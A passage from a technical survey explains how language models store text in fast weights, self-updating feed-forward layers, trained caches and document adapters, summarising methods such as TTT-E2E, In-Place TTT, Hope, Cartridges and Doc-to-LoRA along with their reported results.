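The model stores the claim in the weights of the inner network, which are fast weights. Training sets their initial values, $W_0$, and the model updates them as it reads, so the same weights contain both what the outer loop learned and what the text added. Cai and colleagues go further and let all the layers of a model write to one shared memory, so a shallow layer can read what a deep layer wrote about the previous chunk.

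Test-time training layers update their fast weights by gradient descent, usually with one step per token or chunk, though MesaNet solves for the optimal weights instead. As in linear attention, the training target is always a value vector rather than the next word or the answer to a question about the text.

All later queries use the same written state until the next update. In LaCT, the network stays the same for a whole chunk, and Zhao and Jones made no updates while their models answered. This reuse is the main difference from a transformer's implicit patch.

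By default, the state lasts for one text. Cai and colleagues, for example, reset the fast weights to their learned starting values between sequences. But the reset is optional. When Zhao and Jones measured perplexity, they carried the fast weights over from one stretch of 4,000 tokens to the next. They found that the model adapted to new subject matter but had trouble retaining what it had learned before. Anyone could also save the weights and load them for other users.

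How hard it is to remove one claim depends on the inner network. Among the error-correcting designs, it is easiest with MesaNet's least-squares memory. Someone who knows a token's key and value can subtract its contribution from both sums, allowing for any decay, and solve again. The result is exactly the matrix that the remaining keys and values would have produced. In an inner network with several layers, subtracting the token's term leaves behind its effect on the features, like the half unit in the small example, and every later gradient depended on the altered weights. Removing the claim then requires returning to $W_0$ and rereading the text without the sentence. If the model itself has many layers, this is necessary even with MesaNet or linear attention.

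## Models that update their own feed-forward layers while reading

A TTT layer adds a small network to the model and trains it to match value vectors rather than predict words. Several recent systems instead continue to train some of the model's ordinary feed-forward layers (MLPs) on the text the model is reading. The most direct version uses the pretraining objective, next-token prediction, so a sentence in the prompt changes the same kind of parameter as a sentence in the training data, by much the same procedure.

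### Dynamic evaluation

The idea began as a way to get better predictions out of a finished language model. In dynamic evaluation, which Mikolov and colleagues pioneered and Krause and colleagues extended, the model predicts a token, receives its score, and then takes a gradient step on its error before going on:

$$\ell_t(W) = -\log p_W(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}), \qquad W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\, \nabla \ell_t(W_{t-1})$$

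Scoring token $x_t$ with the weights $W_{t-1}$ is fair because those weights have not yet been trained on it. If a novel keeps mentioning an Inspector Marchetti, each mention raises the probability the model assigns to the name later, even after the early chapters have left its attention window.

Ordinary training doesn't prepare a model to update its weights while reading. It optimizes the weights to predict well as they are, and a few gradient steps from there may or may not help. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) tested this by removing all the attention layers from a small transformer, so that each prediction depended only on the current token. Dynamic evaluation improved this model only slightly. When they instead trained the starting weights so that the model would predict well after its updates, it did almost as well as a transformer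 with full attention on sequences of 128 tokens.

A model with two weights shows how the starting point can matter so much. Suppose the model should output $1$ in texts with British spelling and $-1$ in texts with American spelling, that the two kinds are equally common, and that the output is the product $uw$. With fixed weights, an output of 0 minimizes the average squared error. Both $(u, w) = (1, 0)$ and $(u, w) = (0, 0)$ give this output, so ordinary training doesn't favor one over the other. For a text with correct output $y$, the gradient of $\tfrac{1}{2}(uw - y)^2$ is $(uw - y)\,w$ with respect to $u$ and $(uw - y)\,u$ with respect to $w$. At $(0, 0)$ both are zero, so the weights never change and the output stays at 0 for either kind of text. From $(1, 0)$, one gradient step of size 1 sets $w$ to $y$, and every later output for that text is correct. Training that scores the model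 after its update would therefore favor $(1, 0)$.

### TTT-E2E

Tandon and colleagues call their method TTT-E2E, for end-to-end test-time training. The inner loop is the update above. The outer loop adjusts the starting weights $W_0$ to reduce the loss that the model will have while it updates itself, averaged over many training texts:

$$\mathcal{L}(W_0) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(W_{t-1}) \qquad \text{instead of} \qquad \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(W_0)$$

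$W_{t-1}$ depends on $W_0$ through all the earlier gradient steps, so the outer loop has to differentiate through them. Clark and colleagues had earlier trained an added MLP in a similar way, but they put it only at the end of a transformer that kept full attention, so reading long texts took no less compute.

An update after every token would be slow and unstable, so the full-size models read in batches:

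1. The model processes about a thousand tokens with its current weights. Attention reaches back over the most recent 8,000 tokens only.
2. It averages its next-token losses over the batch and passes the error back through the last quarter of its blocks (a block is one attention layer with its feed-forward part).
3. It changes one MLP in each of those blocks by a single gradient step. The embeddings, attention layers, normalisation layers and earlier blocks stay as they were.
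4. It processes the next thousand tokens with the new weights.

The attention window must be at least as long as a batch, because the weights contain nothing about the current batch until it ends. Larger batches gave worse predictions, while smaller ones made training unstable and wasted computing power. Tandon and colleagues chose to update a quarter of the blocks after tests on a 24-layer model. Updating one or three layers was too little for the model to keep pace with full attention as texts grew longer, while updating six was enough and updating twelve was hardly better. They left the other parts frozen because changing them in the inner loop destabilised the outer loop.

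Each updated block also contains a second MLP that stays fixed while the model reads. It is meant to be a "safe" store for what the model learned before, which training on the prompt could make it forget. All the MLPs are narrower to keep the total number of parameters the same. TTT-E2E needs this store because it writes the text into the weights, whereas a standard transformer keeps the text in its cache, apart from what it learned in training. The second MLP separates the two only partly, since the MLP that is updated also starts from trained values, and a text can overwrite some of them. The main ablations vary the window, the batch size and the number of updated layers, so they don't show how much knowledge the fixed MLP protects.

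The model also updates on its own writing, taking a gradient step on each full batch of tokens it generates before continuing. If it has miscopied a date in its answer, this step could make the wrong date more likely later, even after the sentence has left the attention window. Tandon and colleagues tested generation by giving the models 8,000 tokens of a book, letting them write 8,000 more, and scoring the result with Qwen3-8B. The continuations by TTT-E2E were more predictable to Qwen3-8B than those by full attention, but this is little evidence about whether errors in them persist.

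### Better predictions without better recall

The largest models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 164 billion tokens. Tandon and colleagues measured their loss on held-out books at context lengths from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. TTT-E2E had a lower loss than full attention by about the same margin at every length, whereas Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet, each combined with the same 8,000-token window, fell behind as the context grew. At 128,000 tokens, TTT-E2E processed the prompt 2.7 times as fast as full attention. However, its training was 3.4 times slower than full attention's at a context of 8,000 tokens, where most pretraining takes place.

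Changing the objective also lowered the loss. In models with 760 million parameters and a context of 8,000 tokens, a transformer without inner updates had a loss of 2.827. A design like LaCT, which learns to match value vectors, reached 2.818, and TTT-E2E reached 2.805. Almost all of the improvement from 2.818 to 2.805 came from learning to predict the next token instead of matching value vectors.

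TTT-E2E's lower loss does not appear to come from taking in more of a long text than full attention does. Most of its advantage came from tokens early in the text, and the two models were almost equal near the end. TTT-E2E was already ahead within the first thousand tokens, before it had made any update, when the two models performed the same computation with different weights. Tandon and colleagues suggest that the starting weights of TTT-E2E only have to suit the current batch, since later weights will handle later batches, while the weights of an ordinary transformer have to suit every position at once. If they are right, part of the lower loss is unrelated to remembering the text.

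Their test of exact recall shows the limitation. They hid a pass key in a long, unrelated passage and asked the 3-billion-parameter models for it. The last row of the table gives the share of the passage that lies within the final 8,000 tokens.

| Accuracy by length of text | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| 8K window, no updates | 100% | 50% | 26% | 13% | 7% |
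| Mamba 2 with 8K window | 99% | 49% | 26% | 13% | 7% |
| Gated DeltaNet with 8K window | 100% | 50% | 26% | 13% | 7% |
| TTT-E2E | 100% | 46% | 24% | 13% | 6% |
| *Share of text inside the window* | *100%* | *50%* | *25%* | *12.5%* | *6.25%* |

If the key is equally likely to be anywhere in the passage, the last row also gives the accuracy of a model that always finds the key inside the window and never finds it outside. TTT-E2E did no better. Every pass key was in the text used to update the weights, but the updates did not measurably help the model retrieve it. Results were similar on harder versions of the task. With a number hidden in 128,000 tokens, full attention was right 86 percent of the time and TTT-E2E 5 percent.

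Tandon and colleagues had expected this, since their method compresses the text and a random string is the sort of detail that compression leaves out. A single sentence also has little effect on the update. Ten tokens in a batch of a thousand make up one percent of the average loss, and the model takes only one step on each batch. In Zhao and Jones's experiments, retrieval from a memory trained by gradient descent improved greatly when the model read the text several times. A claim that recurs throughout a document, or that helps to predict much of what follows, should affect the weights more than a pass key does. But training on a text is not good evidence that a model holds any particular claim in it.

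### Rewriting a matrix that is already there

TTT-E2E requires a model trained for the purpose. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, adapted existing models instead. The MLPs in most current models end with a matrix $W$ that multiplies a vector of intermediate activations $z$. In-Place TTT leaves the rest of the MLP fixed and changes $W$ after each chunk of 512 to 1,024 tokens:

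$$W \leftarrow W + \eta \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{chunk}} \hat{v}_t\, z_t^\top$$

The vector $\hat{v}_t$ is a trained mixture of the embeddings of nearby tokens, including some that come after position $t$. Feng and colleagues give an idealised argument for using later tokens. If "Marchetti" follows "Inspector" and the layer stores the embedding of "Marchetti" under the activations for "Inspector", the next "Inspector" will raise the probability of "Marchetti". Storing the embedding of "Inspector" under its own activations would not help predict "Marchetti".

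This formula is the additive rule of linear attention, starting from a trained matrix $W_0$ instead of zero. By the dual form of a linear layer, the layer therefore returns what $W_0$ alone would return plus linear attention to the earlier chunks. A layer that kept $W_0$ fixed and stored the text's contribution in a separate matrix would give the same output for every input. Whether that contribution is "in the model's own weights" depends here only on whether the program stores the two matrices separately or as a sum. The output of TTT-E2E does not separate cleanly into these two parts, because TTT-E2E changes every matrix of a nonlinear MLP.

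Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on about 35 billion further tokens, with and without the inner updates, and tested both versions on RULER, a set of retrieval and tracking tasks in long texts. The updates raised the score from 74.3 to 78.7 at 64,000 tokens and from 74.8 to 77.0 at 128,000, but lowered it from 96.6 to 96.1 at 4,000. These models also had full attention, so a clearer test of what the weights store comes from 4-billion-parameter models that the group trained from scratch with only sliding-window attention. In those models, the updates raised the score from 9.9 to 26.8 at 8,000 tokens, but only from 5.1 to 7.6 at 16,000, twice the training length. A rewritten matrix can thus help with recall, though less than full attention, which gave a score of 38.1 at 8,000 tokens without updates.

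A successor from the same year keeps the location and changes what the model writes. In *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (Ouyang, Cai and Hu, 2026), the target for position $t$ is the vector that the same layer receives at position $t + 1$, passed through a trained matrix. This vector reflects the whole text up to that point, whereas In-Place TTT builds its target from embeddings of a few neighbouring tokens. During training, the model adds up its writes chunk by chunk. In use, it reads the entire prompt first and then makes one change before it answers:

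$$\Delta W = (Y - W X)\, X^\top (X X^\top + \lambda I)^{-1}$$

The columns of $X$ are the activations for up to 8,192 tokens at the end of the prompt, and the columns of $Y$ are their targets. Like a thought patch, this is a least-squares fit of one matrix to many positions. When Ouyang and colleagues left out the final factor, which corrects for overlap between activations, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 12.6 on RULER, compared with 55.8 for the unmodified model and 59.7 with the complete formula.

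Ouyang and colleagues' method improved all four models they tested by about 3 to 4 points on RULER. On LongBench-v2, a test with real documents, it added 5.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B, or 12 more correct answers out of 215. In their tests, In-Place TTT scored 3.2 and 0.9 points above the two unmodified models they tried on LongBench-v2, but 1.7 to 8.5 points below the four unmodified models on RULER. The RULER result is weaker evidence against In-Place TTT than it seems, because the further training covered only 0.1 to 2 billion tokens, and on three of the four models the same training without any inner updates also lowered the score by 4 to 8 points. The two methods also write to the weights differently at test time, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the target. Ouyang and colleagues did isolate it in a separate test on Qwen3-4B, where the next position's vector beat mixtures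 of several positions by about five points or more at every length. They did not report the trained model's score with the final write switched off, which would show how much of the improvement depends on the prompt being in the weights.

### The reset

All three systems discard their updates when the text ends. Feng and colleagues reset the matrix to its pretrained values at each document boundary so that nothing leaks between texts. Ouyang and colleagues restore it after each question. Tandon and colleagues dropped all documents shorter than 8,000 tokens from their pretraining data, partly because resetting the MLPs between documents slowed training. Resets are also common in work described as continual learning. The memory in *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* (Zhang, Ta and colleagues, 2026) starts each sequence at zero, so the learning takes place within one long text.

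Keeping the updates would be easy, since the changed MLPs are ordinary weights that a program can save. It would also change how we classify the resulting beliefs. Suppose TTT-E2E reads that a meeting has moved to five, keeps its new weights, and in next week's session plans an afternoon around that time with nothing about the meeting in the prompt. By the definitions used here, this is a parametric belief, because gradient descent on next-token prediction put the claim in the weights, as in pretraining. If the weights are reset instead, the same updates produce an in-context belief that ends with the session.

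There are good reasons for the reset besides privacy. The outer loop trained the model to start reading from $W_0$, not from the weights left at the end of a long text. Without a reset, later texts would also overwrite what the weights had stored from earlier ones. And each user would need a separate copy of the updated MLPs, which hold 88 million parameters in the 760-million-parameter version of TTT-E2E, while everyone can share one copy of ordinary weights. However, Tandon and colleagues cite a study of a robot that trained itself on video of its own workstation and improved much more without resets. But consecutive video of one workstation is far more uniform than the documents and conversations a language model would process.

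### Memory at several speeds

Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, propose to replace the choice between keeping and resetting with a graded arrangement. They sort the parts of a model by how often they change. In a standard transformer, attention takes account of every new token, so they assign it an infinite update frequency, and the MLPs, which never change after training, have a frequency of zero. They see no reason for the gap between these extremes and fill it with a chain of MLPs that update at different rates:

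$$y_t = \text{MLP}_k(\cdots \text{MLP}_2(\text{MLP}_1(x_t)))$$

Block $\ell$ keeps its weights fixed for $C_\ell$ tokens and then changes them by the sum of the gradient steps for those tokens. For language, the objective is next-token prediction. A block with a smaller $C_\ell$ adapts faster but also forgets faster.

Suppose one block updates every 1,000 tokens and another every 16,000. A message at token 500 gives a meeting time as two, and another at token 20,500 moves it to five. The fast block trains on the first message at token 1,000 and the second at token 21,000. The slow block trains on them at tokens 16,000 and 32,000. Between tokens 21,000 and 32,000, the fast block has trained on the correction, but the slow block has trained only on the original message. The model's output depends on both blocks, so it might give either time.

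Behrouz and colleagues regard such a lag as useful because a slower block may still hold what an update makes a fast block forget. In some versions of the design, training the blocks' starting weights also connects the blocks, which lets the lost knowledge return. This would help when the second message is a forgery, but it preserves an error when the message is a genuine correction.

The complete model, Hope, puts a modified form of Titans in front of this chain. Titans uses slow matrices to compute the keys, the values and the strength of each write. Hope replaces each of these matrices with a small memory that changes as the model reads, so the text affects how later text is written to memory as well as what is stored there. Only the matrix that produces queries stays fixed. The fast Titans part has a small capacity and a complicated learning rule, while the MLP chain has a large capacity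 and a simple rule. Another version, Hope-Attention, uses ordinary softmax attention in front of the chain.

The paper's continual-learning experiments start from two Llama 3 models, with about 8 billion and 3 billion parameters. Behrouz and colleagues assigned the models' pretrained MLPs to different update rates and trained the models on another 15 billion tokens. They then used three datasets to test class-incremental learning, where a model has to learn new categories over time without losing its ability to classify examples from earlier ones. The first dataset, CLINC, has 22,500 requests to a digital assistant, in 150 categories. The second has 3,083 questions from bank customers, in 77 categories. For the third, they sampled 10,000 training and 1,000 test descriptions from Wikipedia, in 70 categories.

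Hope, the version with updating MLPs, had the highest accuracy on all three datasets. The other methods included elastic weight consolidation, which discourages changes to weights that earlier tasks depend on, and InCA, which combines a prompt with an external learner. The most informative comparison is with the same Llama model with fixed MLPs and examples in its prompt. It had received the same 15 billion tokens of extra training, so that training can't account for Hope's lead over it.

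### Are short-term and long-term memory two ends of one range?

Behrouz and colleagues define memory as any change that an input causes in a network, so short-term and long-term memory differ in how often the changes occur. In their framework, pretraining is in-context learning with an enormous context, and test-time training is in-context learning whose results do not "persist once the current context is removed".

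The best argument for this view compares two layers. A simplified MLP multiplies the attention output by a trained matrix, and linear attention with a trained starting state multiplies the same vector by a matrix of the same size. The two matrices can be identical before the model reads anything, and they differ afterwards only because the linear-attention matrix changes with each token. If those updates became gradually less frequent, from every token to every thousand tokens to every million, no single step would turn the matrix from a record of the text into a store of knowledge.

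The classification experiments support the narrower claim that a model can learn well at speeds between the two extremes. They don't test whether a belief written at an intermediate speed behaves like one from the prompt, like one from pretraining, or in some third way. The comparison with the fixed Llama model also changes two things at once, letting the MLPs learn and giving them different rates. The datasets have roughly 40 to 150 examples per category, so success on them doesn't show that a block would retain a fact that appeared once, such as a meeting time, and the TTT-E2E recall test gives some reason to doubt that it would.

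The definition is also part of the reason everything fits on one range. Any two parts that change can be ordered by how often they do so, and Behrouz and colleagues count even the running averages of gradients inside a training algorithm as memories. The ordering leaves out other differences that matter for a claim, including how long it lasts, how many people share the weights that hold it, and what objective shaped those weights. The updated MLPs of TTT-E2E change every thousand tokens whether or not someone resets them at the end of the text, but a claim stored in them lasts for an hour if they are reset and may last for years if they aren't. In one version of the multi-speed design, each block returns to a learned starting state when the context of the slower block above it ends, so its lifetime depends on that block's schedule as well as its own.

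### The five questions for self-updating feed-forward layers

When these systems read a claim, they write it into feed-forward weights that already hold what the model learned in training. The claim also passes through attention, so at first it is in the KV cache too. In TTT-E2E, each cached entry drops out after 8,000 tokens, which can happen in the middle of a document. The claim then remains only in the updated MLPs and in whatever later tokens picked up through attention. The full-attention models with In-Place TTT keep it in both the cache and the weights until the document ends.

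TTT-E2E updates its feed-forward layers by gradient descent on next-token prediction, and Hope updates its MLP blocks the same way when it processes language. In-Place TTT uses an additive formula, and its successor solves a least-squares problem over the prompt. During the update, all four train on the document's own text and not on questions about it, although the outer training can favour updates that are useful later.

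These models use the same updated weights for every query until the next update. TTT-E2E updates its weights after about every thousand tokens. The successor to In-Place TTT computes a new matrix for each prompt and uses it for the whole answer.

The claim normally lasts for one text and one user. Without the reset, the claim lasts until later updates overwrite it, and anyone who loads the saved weights will also get it. In a chain of blocks, different blocks can retain it for different lengths of time.

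Undoing all the updates from a text is simple because the program still has the original weights. To remove a single claim, someone using In-Place TTT can subtract the sentence's contribution from a layer if they have its activations and targets, because the updates are additive. However, later activations in higher layers will already reflect the claim, and so will the cache. In TTT-E2E, each gradient depends on the weights left by earlier batches, so removing a sentence exactly requires restoring a copy of the weights from before it and rereading the rest without it. This takes little compute within one document, but if a model had kept its updates for a year, it would have to reread every text it had read since that sentence.

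## Documents compiled into a cache or an adapter

TTT-E2E and similar systems train on whatever text they are reading and normally discard the result. A company whose staff ask about the same document every day can instead process it once, in advance, and save the result in a file, as a cache or a change to the model's weights. Either one can be produced by gradient descent or by a forward pass, which runs a network without training it.

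Take an archive of 100,000 tokens of project emails, one of which moves a weekly meeting to five. There are at least four ways to make it available to a model:

1. The model reads the archive as a prompt, which fills the KV cache.
2. Gradient descent adjusts a much smaller cache, called a Cartridge, until the model answers questions about the archive as if it had the text.
3. Gradient descent trains a document LoRA, an adapter that holds the contents of one document.
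4. A second network processes the archive and outputs an adapter in a single forward pass, as in the method Doc-to-LoRA.

| | Forward pass | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Cache | Ordinary prompt | Cartridge |
| Weights | Doc-to-LoRA | Document LoRA |

Working systems occupy all four cells of the table, so where information is stored does not determine how it is written. The familiar pairings, a cache filled by reading and weights changed by gradient descent, are only two of the four. Doc-to-LoRA writes an adapter with a forward pass, although gradient descent trained the second network that does this. Gradient descent also trained the matrices that compute keys and values for an ordinary prompt. In both cases that training can end before anyone has the archive, and the archive only goes through a forward pass.

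### Training a cache to replace a document

A Llama model with 70 billion parameters needs 84 gigabytes of memory for the cache of a single 128,000-token prompt. To reduce this cost, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025), in *Cartridges*, keep the model frozen and train a cache with a small, fixed number of entries $p$. For each new token, attention averages over the trained entries and the real ones together:

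$$o_t = \sum_{j=1}^{p} a_{t,j}\, z_j + \sum_{i \le t} a_{t,i}\, v_i$$

Each trained value $z_j$ has a trained key that helps determine its coefficient. The second sum covers the user's question and the answer so far. Like a trained starting state in a recurrent model, a Cartridge is memory set by training that the model would normally fill by processing text.

Eyuboglu and colleagues first trained the cache to predict the next token of the document. It reproduced the text almost perfectly with 107 times less memory than the ordinary cache, but the model answered other kinds of questions badly. They therefore developed a procedure called self-study:

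1. Put a chunk of 512 to 4,096 tokens from the document in the model's prompt.
2. Have the model write a user's message about the chunk, following a generic instruction such as to ask a question or request a summary.
3. Have the same model answer the message with the chunk still in its prompt.
4. Train the cache so that the model, without the chunk, gives the same next-token probabilities throughout this conversation.

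The last step is context distillation, which trains a model or a cache without a text to give the answers that the model gives with the text in its prompt. Researchers have used it since at least 2021 for behavioural instructions, worked examples and long documents, as Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) note in *Doc-to-LoRA*. For a Cartridge $Z$, a chunk $c$ and a conversation $x$, the loss is

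$$\sum_{(x,\,c)} \sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid c, x_{<i}) \,\big\|\, p_Z(\cdot \mid x_{<i})\big), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_w P(w) \ln \frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}.$$

The KL divergence on the right measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. For example, with the email in its prompt, the model might give "five" a probability of 0.9 and "two" a probability of 0.1. If it gave each word 0.5 with the Cartridge instead, the divergence would be about 0.37. The divergence is zero when the two sets match. Ordinary next-token training would use only the word the model wrote. On a translation test, a model trained on the same conversations scored 33.5 with context distillation and 24.9 with next-token prediction.

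Cartridges matched the quality of the full prompt with, on average, 38.6 times less memory across the tests. The reduction was up to 10-fold for patient records and up to 100-fold for research papers. Self-study also works on documents that are too long for the model's context window. Eyuboglu and colleagues compressed a 484,000-token textbook of Kalamang, a language with little written material, into a Cartridge for a Llama model with a 128,000-token window. The model translated about as well with this Cartridge as with a 60,000-token selection prepared by hand. But training a Cartridge for an 8-billion-parameter model takes about half an hour on eight H100 processors, which is far more computation than one pass over the text.

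Some documents can be compressed much more than others. In *Cartridges at Scale*, Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert (2026) trained a separate cache for each document with Qwen3-8B, then loaded the right cache for each question.

| What the model had | Patient records | Stories and articles | Financial reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 87.4% | 82.5% | 66.8% |
| Cache compressed 2 times | 81.1% | 78.6% | 62.7% |
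| Cache compressed 10 times | 80.1% | 77.6% | 50.7% |
| Cache compressed 100 times | 77.3% | 76.4% | 23.0% |
| No document | 37.5% | 43.6% | 2.9% |

The financial questions require a formula with exact figures from the report, while the others in this table are multiple choice. The reports are also short, about a thousand tokens on average, so compressing one by a factor of 100 leaves only about ten entries. But short technical documents lost almost nothing at the same ratio, which suggests that the exact figures are the main difficulty.

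### Questions about something else

Self-study conversations are always about the document, so the loss does not penalise a Cartridge for disturbing the model on other subjects. *Cartridges++* (Laguna, Monteiro and colleagues, 2026) tested loaded Cartridges on 1,500 general-knowledge questions and 541 questions with strict formatting instructions, none about the document. The Cartridges lowered performance on both sets, and by more than putting the full document in the prompt would have. In its explanations, the model sometimes invented quotations from the document or credited the document with the answer to an unrelated question. It also tended to answer questions about the document when the document did not contain the answer.

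Laguna and colleagues argue that attention can largely ignore an ordinary cache when the question is unrelated to the document, but that trained entries lose this property. Methods that delete entries from an ordinary cache without retraining the rest hardly affected answers to unrelated questions, but they did worse than trained caches on questions about the document.

In the original paper, accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell only from 54.7 percent with a small Cartridge to 54.3 percent with a larger one. That drop excludes whatever accuracy the model had already lost with the small Cartridge, so it does not necessarily conflict with these results.

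*Cartridges++* offers two remedies. The first is to mix general conversations into the training data and train the Cartridge to respond to them as the model would without any document. Making these conversations 1 percent of the data helped substantially, and 5 percent was a good compromise, but much larger shares reduced accuracy on the document. The second is a router that compares each new question with the self-study questions and loads the Cartridge only if they are similar enough. It accepted over 90 percent of questions about the document and rejected over 90 percent of the others. When it wrongly rejects a question, the model has to answer without the document.

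Combining Cartridges can cause similar trouble. Eyuboglu and colleagues joined pairs of separately trained Cartridges for company reports, and the model predicted the correct answers to questions about both companies better than with either Cartridge alone. But when Hardalov and colleagues loaded twenty separately trained caches of patient records, accuracy fell to 26.0 percent, from 73.6 percent with only the right cache loaded. Guessing would give 20 percent. Training each cache with others present raised accuracy to 77.8 percent with all twenty loaded and 79.0 percent with only the right one. A trained cache thus seems to work reliably only in situations like those in its training, both in the subject and in whether other caches are loaded.

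### Training an adapter

A LoRA adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix:

$$W' = W + BA, \qquad W'x = Wx + B(Ax)$$

LoRA adds a product $BA$ to a weight matrix. If $A$ has $r$ rows and $B$ has $r$ columns, this change has rank at most $r$. In *Cartridges*, LoRA scored 4.5 points lower on translation than a trained cache when each used about 0.6 gigabytes of memory. As the adapter grew to about a gigabyte, the model's MMLU accuracy fell from 54.7 to 45.3 percent.

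A document LoRA can also work alongside a cache. In *Rethinking LoRA Memory Through the Lens of KV Cache Compression*, Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained adapters on 20 stories and 20 patient records for two models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. The same models had generated the training data, which were short questions and answers, from passages of about 64 words. At test time, the researchers put the document in the prompt, deleted anywhere from none to all of its cache entries, and compared the answers with and without the adapter. They scored answers from 0 to 100 by their overlap with reference answers.

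When the cache was intact, the adapter added little, and on the stories it sometimes made answers slightly worse. With the document removed entirely from the cache, the adapter raised scores by about 13 points on the stories and by 15 to 21 points on the patient records. With 1 percent of the cache left, the gain was about half as large. But the adapter did not fully make up for the missing text. On its own it brought scores to between 19 and 26, while Llama scored 24.6 on the patient records with a tenth of the cache and no adapter.

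The adapter and the document agreed in all these tests, so the small gain with an intact cache shows only that the adapter was mostly redundant. The tests don't show whether the model would follow the text if the two gave different times for the meeting.

The adapters usually worked best when the base model processed the document without them and used them only to answer. This fits their training, which used prompts that contained questions but no document.

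What the adapters trained on mattered even more. Training on the document's raw text left them hardly better than no document at all. When the training prompt included the source passage along with the question, scores reached only 11 to 13, probably because the model could copy the answer from the prompt and the adapter did not have to store it. The Cartridge trained on raw text had failed in much the same way. In both a cache and an adapter, then, training on a text did not by itself let the model answer questions about it. (Thought patches likewise depend on the choice of sample queries.)

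### Writing an adapter in one pass

Doc-to-LoRA avoids training a separate adapter for every document by using a hypernetwork, a network that outputs weights for another network. In the main version, for Google's small model Gemma 2 2B, it works as follows:

1. The frozen Gemma model processes the document, and the program records the vectors at every layer.
2. For each layer, eight trained queries attend to these vectors and collect information from them.
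3. The hypernetwork turns each of the eight results into one row of $A$ and one column of $B$.
4. The program adds $BA$ to the last matrix of that layer's MLP.

Each column of $B$ and the matching row of $A$ form an outer product, like the update linear attention writes for each token. Doc-to-LoRA writes eight of these per layer for each chunk of up to 8,000 tokens. It splits longer documents into chunks, processes each chunk separately and adds the resulting products, giving $BA = \sum_k B^{(k)} A^{(k)}$.

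Charakorn and colleagues trained the hypernetwork on about 3.2 million texts, mostly web pages with ten generated questions each. The loss is again the KL divergence from the model with the text in its prompt, but the gradients update the hypernetwork instead of one document's adapter. Training took five days on eight H200 processors. The hypernetwork can then produce an adapter for a new document in less than a second, whereas ordinary context distillation with 25 generated questions took more than seven minutes on long documents.

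In a recall test, Gemma could almost always retrieve a number hidden in filler text after the text was converted, up to a length of about 40,000 tokens, which is five times its context window. But Charakorn and colleagues trained a separate hypernetwork for this test, always with the same question about the "special magic number". The hypernetwork could therefore learn to discard everything else in the text, which a hypernetwork for real documents cannot do.

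The question-answering results give a better idea of what the method can store. Each is a percentage of the score the same model reached with the text in its prompt. The program shortened that text when it was too long.

| Test | Doc-to-LoRA | Distillation on generated questions | Distillation on the test question itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, short passages (100 examples) | 87% | 65% | 99% |
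| 2WikiMultihopQA, long documents | 86% | 75% | 90% |
| MultiFieldQA, long documents | 48% | 53% | 104% |
| QASPER, research papers | 53% | 48% | 95% |

The method in the last column is impractical because nobody knows a user's question in advance. But it shows that an adapter of this size can store the answer to any one question, so the problem is storing enough for all the questions that might come. The 86 percent on 2WikiMultihopQA needs some caution, because the model scored only 34 out of 100 with the text in its prompt and had probably seen much of the underlying Wikipedia material in training.

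The generated adapters also interfere with unrelated questions. Charakorn and colleagues replaced the SQuAD passages with the sentence "You are a useful assistant" and asked the original questions. The base model scored 20.1 with that sentence in its prompt, but only 9.6 with an adapter generated from the sentence. Ordinary distillation caused no such drop. They suspect that the hypernetwork had learned to expect questions about its input, and suggest adding irrelevant questions to the training data. Laguna and colleagues do much the same for caches with data mixing.

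In another experiment, Charakorn and colleagues had the hypernetwork output a small KV cache for Qwen3-4B instead of an adapter. Recall on the hidden-number test was nearly perfect up to 8,000 tokens. The same design can therefore fill either cell in the forward-pass column, depending on whether it outputs a cache or an adapter.

In *Internalizer*, Devine, Ryan and colleagues (2026) use a hypernetwork to generate adapters for DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, about twenty times as many as the largest model in earlier work of this kind. Most of the hypernetwork is a shared trunk that can serve different models through thin input and output layers. They trained the trunk on five small models before moving it to DeepSeek, where training took about three more days on 64 H200 processors.

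Devine and colleagues then tested how well DeepSeek could reproduce unseen documents of up to 4,096 tokens. Its most probable next token was correct 84.9 percent of the time with the adapter and 63.4 percent without it. In this kind of test, the model receives the document's true text up to each token it predicts, with or without the adapter, although they describe the context as empty apart from a three-word instruction. If the model had to write the whole document unaided, each mistake would affect later predictions.

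At 8,192 tokens, the advantage nearly disappeared, and at 16,384 tokens accuracy fell to between 22 and 25 percent, far below the unmodified model's. Devine and colleagues have not yet tested question answering. Caches and adapters trained on raw text did badly at question answering, so accurate reproduction is weak evidence that the model can use the information in a document. They plan to train the hypernetwork on real questions next.

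### Wording, sources and links between passages

An ordinary cache has an entry for every token, so the model can usually copy a phrase or a figure from it. Training a Cartridge or document LoRA on generated questions does little to make it store details that none of the questions required, and exact figures in the financial reports disappear quickly under compression. The Internalizer does train on exact wording, but the model still predicts about one token in seven wrongly, even when given the correct preceding text.

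Answers are harder to trace to their sources when documents are compiled than when they are in an ordinary prompt. With a prompt, the attention coefficients give some indication of which tokens contributed to an answer, and a user can check the text. The entries of a Cartridge start as the cache of the document's first tokens, but training then adjusts them all together, so none of them corresponds to a particular email. This matters because a model can invent quotations, as Laguna and colleagues' tests showed. Devine and colleagues label each chunk with a document identifier and a position so that later versions might cite their sources, but they have not tested this. Because Doc-to-LoRA and the Internalizer keep a separate block for each chunk, someone could remove one block and see whether the answer changes.

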